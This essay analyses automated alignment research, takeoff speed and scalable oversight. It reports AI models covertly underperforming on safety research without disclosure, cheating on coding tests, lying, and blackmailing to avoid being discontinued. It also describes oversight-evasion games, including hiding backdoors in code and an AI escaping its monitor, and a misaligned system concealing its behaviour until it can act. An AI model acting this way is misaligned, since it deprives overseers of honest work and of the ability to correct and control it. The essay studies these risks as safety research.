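People have to oversee an automated researcher's work on oversight. If they can't reliably judge it, they may mistake a faulty method for a sound one and use it to approve every later system. They therefore need some of the oversight they want this research to provide before they can trust it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, makes a related argument. In Chen and colleagues' summary, an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise because flawed human judgment lets its errors pass unnoticed.

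This can happen without the model plotting anything. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. Greenblatt added that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out faults in its own work, because it would lose reward for them.

Filan raised a version of the circularity problem in 2023. He argued that an AI system able to solve alignment would have to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong, and that this combination already sounds dangerous. If people could align such a system, he asked, what problems would be left for it to solve? Leike replied that superintelligence would bring further problems, and that nobody knew the order in which a model's skills would develop. Developers could measure how good a model was at lying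 or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped with research. If the useful skills came first, people could start with a system they didn't have to trust much.

This is a good answer for the first step. The circle is also incomplete, because people can check some results without trusting whoever produced them. Chen and colleagues didn't have to take an agent's word that its method worked, because they had chosen the benchmarks in advance and kept one secret. People can also verify a mathematical guarantee by computer, though they still have to decide whether it guarantees the right thing. The difficulty remains for failures that have no test. Chen and colleagues note that some of these failures may first appear in the most advanced models, while others may have seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a benchmark.

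The later steps are harder because mistakes can accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of aligning its successor, and every step has to succeed. The chance that all ten of the first ten steps succeed is only about 60%. Transformer compares this to the telephone game, in which an instruction to check work carefully might turn into one to make it look carefully checked. Independent tests at every step would help, but the people running them would have less and less time if the generations came faster.

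In November OpenAI reported a problem of this kind in ordinary work. Its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety tasks without saying so, and the company's monitors had mostly failed to flag it. As quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research, but only about 10% when they were described as safety research.

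Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy behind this. A simpler explanation is that the model judged the safety tasks ethically doubtful but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the cause, such a model would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, which is a problem for anyone relying on automated alignment research to meet the deadline. OpenAI had not found the gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so good behaviour in one generation of automated researchers doesn't guarantee it in the next.

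Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to evaluate work that has no objective score, which would reduce the need for human judgment. But people would first need to know that a method tested on questions with known answers also works on questions without them, and this is still an unsolved problem in oversight research.

### Which human work to do first

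Automating alignment research would leave people with a smaller research programme but an earlier deadline. For example, if AI systems take over most alignment research in year 3, people have to be able to judge that research by then, even if no system can do irreversible harm until year 8. That deadline may be close. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, less than sixteen months from now.

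The least urgent work for people is work that agents can already do and that can be scored reliably, such as writing code for experiments or searching for the best way to train away a fault that already has good benchmarks. Companies still need this work for the models they sell, but a year of human effort on it now may save only a few weeks later. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine the results.

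Building those benchmarks becomes more urgent, especially for failures that nobody measures yet. So does starting tests that take a long time to run, because faster researchers can't shorten them much. Before an automated researcher takes over the research, people also need ways to catch it if it cheats or quietly does poor work. Persuading companies and governments to act on the results becomes more urgent too, since faster research won't necessarily make them decide faster.

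Training people to judge research may be one of the easier preparations. In Baig and colleagues' study, discussing proposals and keeping only strongly confident judgments together raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Models may eventually judge as well as people, which would make this work less urgent too, but somebody has to be able to tell when that happens. Halving the ten-point uncertainty in each model's score would take about four times as many pairs of proposals, or nearly 370, and experienced researchers would have to read and discuss them.

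## What the speed at which the gap opens still decides

In the earlier worked example, the gap opened gradually, with a warning in year 3 and a deadline in year 8. Suppose instead that it opens abruptly and nobody sees any sign of it before year 8. The deadline is still year 8, and the lead time is still equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 years.

If the gap opens abruptly, people who start now still succeed with probability 2/3, because they don't depend on the warning. People who wait for the warning have no chance, since even the three-year programme would finish in year 11. Starting now therefore raises the probability of success from 0 to 2/3, compared with an increase from 1/3 to 2/3 if the gap opens gradually.

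Someone who is unsure which will happen can average the two. If p is the probability of gradual opening, then

gain from starting now = (2 − p) / 3

The gain from starting early is 1/2 for someone who thinks the gap is equally likely to open suddenly or gradually, and about 0.37 for someone 90% sure that it will open gradually. In this example, moving from certainty that the gap will open suddenly to certainty that it will open gradually only halves the gain.

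In the table, the warning comes in year 3 if the gap opens gradually and at the deadline if it opens abruptly. Other deadlines and lead times give different results.

| Deadline | Possible lead times | Start now | Wait, gradual opening | Wait, abrupt opening | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 3, 6 or 12 years | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 if gradual, 2/3 if abrupt |
| Year 5 | 3, 6 or 12 years | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 either way |
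| Year 8 | 1.5, 3 or 6 years | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 if gradual, 1 if abrupt |
| Year 8 | 0.75, 1.5 or 3 years | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 if gradual, 1 if abrupt |

If the deadline is in year 5, the speed at which the gap opens makes no difference, because even the shortest programme needs more than two years of warning. If lead times are very short, waiting is completely safe when the gap opens gradually but hopeless when it opens abruptly. So if AI researchers do shorten the lead time, how the gap opens will matter more, unless they also bring the deadline nearer.

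The figures for gradual opening also assume that a clear warning comes in year 3 and that people act on it at once. If the warning comes later than year 5, waiting fails for all three original lead times, as it does under abrupt opening.

### Who does the research

Shlegeris described in a 2022 post how takeoff speed changes the job of an alignment researcher. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, a much larger group of commercial researchers will later encounter many of the same problems in weaker systems. People working early are then in effect collaborating with them, and have to guess what those researchers will neglect.

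He expected developers to use simple versions of some oversight methods without being urged to, because a company that already asks its models questions will naturally ask them to help evaluate the next model. He had come to see Christiano's and Irving's early proposals less as inventions than as studies of how far such obvious methods could go. His prediction has held up well for AI feedback, which companies adopted quickly, but not yet for debate.

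If Shlegeris is right, a gradual opening of the gap weakens the case for early work in a way the table leaves out. The newcomers may shorten the lead time once the warning comes, at least for work that people can do in parallel, so each early researcher would add less.

That depends on the newcomers solving the right problems. One participant in the discussion imagined engineers who fix a self-driving car's faults one at a time until they have 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car then behaves well most of the time, but almost nothing the engineers learned applies to another kind of AI. An industry could spend a great deal on this kind of alignment without getting closer to supervising a superhuman system.

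The more serious reply concerned concealment. The participant who made it said that RLHF trains away only the faults people notice, and thought that repairs could even add hidden ones. The participant argued that when Facebook tried to reduce misinformation by promoting official accounts of events, it sometimes spread errors that were harder to spot because most official sources shared them.

This theory is hard to test because, as its author admitted, a perfectly hidden fault leaves no example to point to. But the effect appears where researchers know the right answers, as when Google DeepMind's model learned to fool its judge. In the worked example, if hidden faults delay the warning by just over two years, a gradual opening becomes as dangerous as an abrupt one for people who wait.

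### Learning from failures

If the gap opens gradually, the main hope is that developers will learn from each failure before the next system arrives. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike describes a case where they did. Early in 2025, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were behaving badly, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and in experiments most such models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued.

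Over about six months, Anthropic's models improved a great deal on its automated audits, in which one model tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. To reduce the blackmail and similar behaviour, the company added some training examples and adjusted what it rewarded. The rate of such behaviour was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, but other tests and users' impressions matched their results. He expects the automated alignment researcher to emerge through many small improvements to present models, so safeguards can change as the models do.

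Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, writing that AI is in effect already coming to intend what people want, though he is "not fully convinced". According to Transformer, he thinks developers can fail many times and still recover, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. He compares this to engineers studying a collapsed bridge before building the next one. He expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to cross the range of human intelligence, and he expects each well-behaved model to help align a slightly stronger one.

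Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, accepts most of this evidence but argues that it doesn't cover the hard part. People could correct the models of that time because they could read a transcript and see what was wrong with it, but they would have no reliable way to find out what was wrong with a system smarter than they were. The misbehaving models had also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved even in invented scenarios. Hubinger worried most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence earns reward. Developers had done little of this training yet.

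In the discussion that followed, Hubinger agreed with Garriga-Alonso that one new model was unlikely to take over the world by itself. He feared instead that a misaligned model would help design its successor and give it the same aims. Unlike a bridge collapse, this kind of fault could pass through several generations of models before anyone saw damage.

Leike concedes much of the point, writing that once people no longer understand what models are doing, improving them will feel like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Anthropic also made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, although its oversight research focused on them for much of the year. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety tasks partly supports both positions, since OpenAI's staff caught and measured it but didn't find the exact cause.

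Researchers don't have to wait for alignment failures to arise naturally. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known fault so they can check whether a method finds it. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance, and gave better than even odds that they could do the same for models that only pretend to be aligned, if that problem arises. The more realistic these experiments are, the less researchers need the gap to open gradually to learn the same lessons.

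### Steady progress and steep losses

Even if AI improves at a constant rate, overseers may lose control of it at a rate that is far from constant. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the relationship. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
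- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model playing an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company within five simulated months, while another plays its monitor and a third decides what happens.

The researchers used up to 14 models per game, from a small Llama model to a 2025 version of GPT-4o. As a rough measure of general ability they took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, based on how often it won. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

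Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the Guard's rating in the game and H is the Houdini's.

Suppose an overseer starts 400 points ahead and never improves, while the system it oversees gains 100 points a year. The overseer's chance of success falls from 91% to 76% over the first two years, then to 50% after four years and 24% after six. It falls fastest in the middle years, even though the system improves at a constant rate.

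The overseer's success can fall much more steeply, because general ability and skill at a particular task need not rise at the same rate. Engels and colleagues model skill as flat until a system is able enough to attempt the task, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once it performs perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. If each 100 points of general ability added 300 points of skill at evading oversight, the overseer's success would drop from 91% to 5% in three years. Before that, while the system was still too weak to attempt evasion, the company would have seen its AI improve year after year with no effect on oversight.

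Small losses also matter when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. A company might need its oversight to work every month, with one failure meaning it loses control for good. If the chance of failure is 1% each month, the company has even odds of keeping control for almost six years. If the chance is 10%, that period falls to less than seven months.

For a system 400 points above its overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These figures assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

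The estimates are also extrapolations. The strongest model in the study was 274 points above the weakest, so no two players were 400 points apart. The researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and people could often spot the hidden functions easily.

The slopes of the fitted lines are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, and it hardly helped Houdinis at all in Debate and Wargames. Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code, but mainly because more capable models more often wrote a hidden function that worked. The working ones were no harder to catch. A company that regularly replaced its overseer with a better model might therefore keep oversight from getting worse on some tasks, as long as it could trust the replacement.

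Hubinger and another participant in the 2025 discussion disagreed about whether each replacement would have a harder job than the last. Hubinger argued that AI progress is smooth but exponential, so each new model is further ahead of its predecessor. The other participant, who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, answered that scores like Chatbot Arena's have risen roughly linearly, which keeps the gap about the same. Under the Elo formula, a constant gap in the relevant ratings means a constant success rate. But the gap stays constant only if the previous model is the overseer, because people's ratings don't rise with each release. Human overseers would fall further behind whether progress is linear or exponential.

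A model's behaviour can also change suddenly without a sudden change in its ability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI system with bad aims that could hide 95% of what it was doing. It would have good reason to do nothing, since people might catch it. A system that was certain it could hide everything could act. The second system might come only a few hours after the first, and until then the operators would have seen good behaviour. The example assumes a system that has such aims and understands its situation well.

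### Whether people would heed a warning

In an online discussion of takeoff speed from the time of GPT-3, one participant imagined a developer called OpenSoft. It has built a system the size of a human brain, which makes GPT-3 look as primitive as GPT-1 and will clearly earn a lot of money, though it still makes silly mistakes. Outside researchers warn that the system may already be deceiving its makers and may be able to take over the world. OpenSoft's staff reply that AI progress rarely jumps, and that nobody has yet seen a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that reveals the danger. They conclude that any fault in the new system will be mild and instructive, and they release it.

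The other participant, who expected gradual progress, thought this scenario quite likely and would probably have sided with the staff on the risk of catastrophe. He argued that past tenfold increases in scale had not changed AI's general ability nearly enough to make a takeover plausible after the next one. He would not have used the same argument to rule out deception. He agreed that the lack of a warning shot was a general reason to think such alarms mistaken, as a starting point before looking at the particular arguments.

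He had some grounds for this. Yudkowsky had earlier suspected that GPT-3 was hiding an ability to balance brackets, but the evidence suggested that it wasn't very good at balancing them. A company that stopped for every such alarm would never release anything.

How much the lack of warnings should reassure OpenSoft depends on how visible failures are. Suppose its staff think there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, and that a safe system would never set off a warning. If 80% of dangerous systems would have caused visible trouble by this stage, the absence of trouble lowers the chance to about 2%. If training hides most faults, so that only 20% would have caused visible trouble, the chance falls only to about 8%. People who are confident that the gap will open gradually may settle on 2% when they should settle on 8%, and so release a system they would otherwise have held back.

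OpenAI likewise released Astra after inconclusive tests. It had already received warnings and had paused a training run in response to one, but the warnings did not prevent the release.

People may even take more care over an abrupt danger than a gradual one. In a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal, the physicist Arthur Compton and others calculated before the first nuclear test that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. There is no such obvious moment to do the calculation when a danger grows by small steps, and each step looks much like the last one, which did no harm. Pollution is a familiar example, and governments have had mixed success in controlling it.

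### Slower takeoff, earlier effects

Christiano is the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff will be gradual. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as succeeding Hanson and reviving some of Hanson's arguments. But Christiano's version offers little reason to delay superalignment research.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody will build it first. AI slightly worse than superintelligence would still transform the world. Large effects should therefore come before superintelligence, and a slower takeoff means they come sooner. Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3%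 today, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

In the worked example, suppose superintelligence arrives in year 8 whether the gap opens abruptly or gradually. If the gap opens abruptly, overseers can judge AI's work until then. If it opens gradually, AI will already be doing work that people can't judge some years before that, and the deadline might fall in year 5. People who start now would then have less time, and their chance of success would be 1/3 instead of 2/3.

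Yudkowsky objected that a slow takeoff brings large effects "sooner" only relative to superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect the large effects to come later from today. He is right that nobody can simply hold the date of superintelligence fixed. A gradual takeoff brings the deadline closer only if it moves the earlier effects forward by more than it delays superintelligence.

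He also doubted that almost-finished technology has almost the same effects as the finished version, since chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but don't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers deliberately make AI useful at every stage. So far, language models fit Christiano's account better, because they became commercially important long before anyone called them superhuman, though this doesn't rule out a later jump.

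Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff, and in a later discussion he put the chance of a fast one, by his economic definition, at about 30%. If the gap opened abruptly only in those cases, an early start in the original example would gain about 0.43. His warnings this year also show that someone can expect gradual progress and still think little time is left.

### Hurrying in order to go gradually

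Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that developers should move quickly now so that the dangerous period will be gradual. Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. Two writers from outside the company later set out the strongest case they could for this view, without fully accepting it.

They grant that a slow takeoff far in the future would be even safer, if people could choose it, but they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. When they wrote, only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and coordination among them seemed easier than it would be later. Developers also had a fairly small stock of unused chips, which limited how far AI could leap ahead at once. They add that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can experiment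 on powerful systems and governments tend to respond to things that already exist.

One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can bring AGI forward much more easily than it can slow the takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, expects later AGI to be followed by a slower takeoff. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer to arrive and will also improve more slowly afterwards. AI will probably also take over the fastest methods of improvement first, since it can rewrite software much sooner than it can build chip factories. On this account, institutions get more warning if AGI arrives late.

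Forethought has the stronger case on the underlying technology, but the argument for hurrying is stronger on coordination and unused chips, which people can partly control.

Hurrying helps people who wait for the warning before starting research only if it lengthens the time between the warning and the deadline. Suppose it brings the warning forward from year 3 to year 1 and the deadline from year 8 to year 7. The interval grows from five years to six, and the probability that waiting succeeds rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the same as for starting today. But if the deadline moves to year 5, the interval shrinks to four years. Waiting still succeeds with probability 1/3, while the probability for people who start today falls from 2/3 to 1/3.
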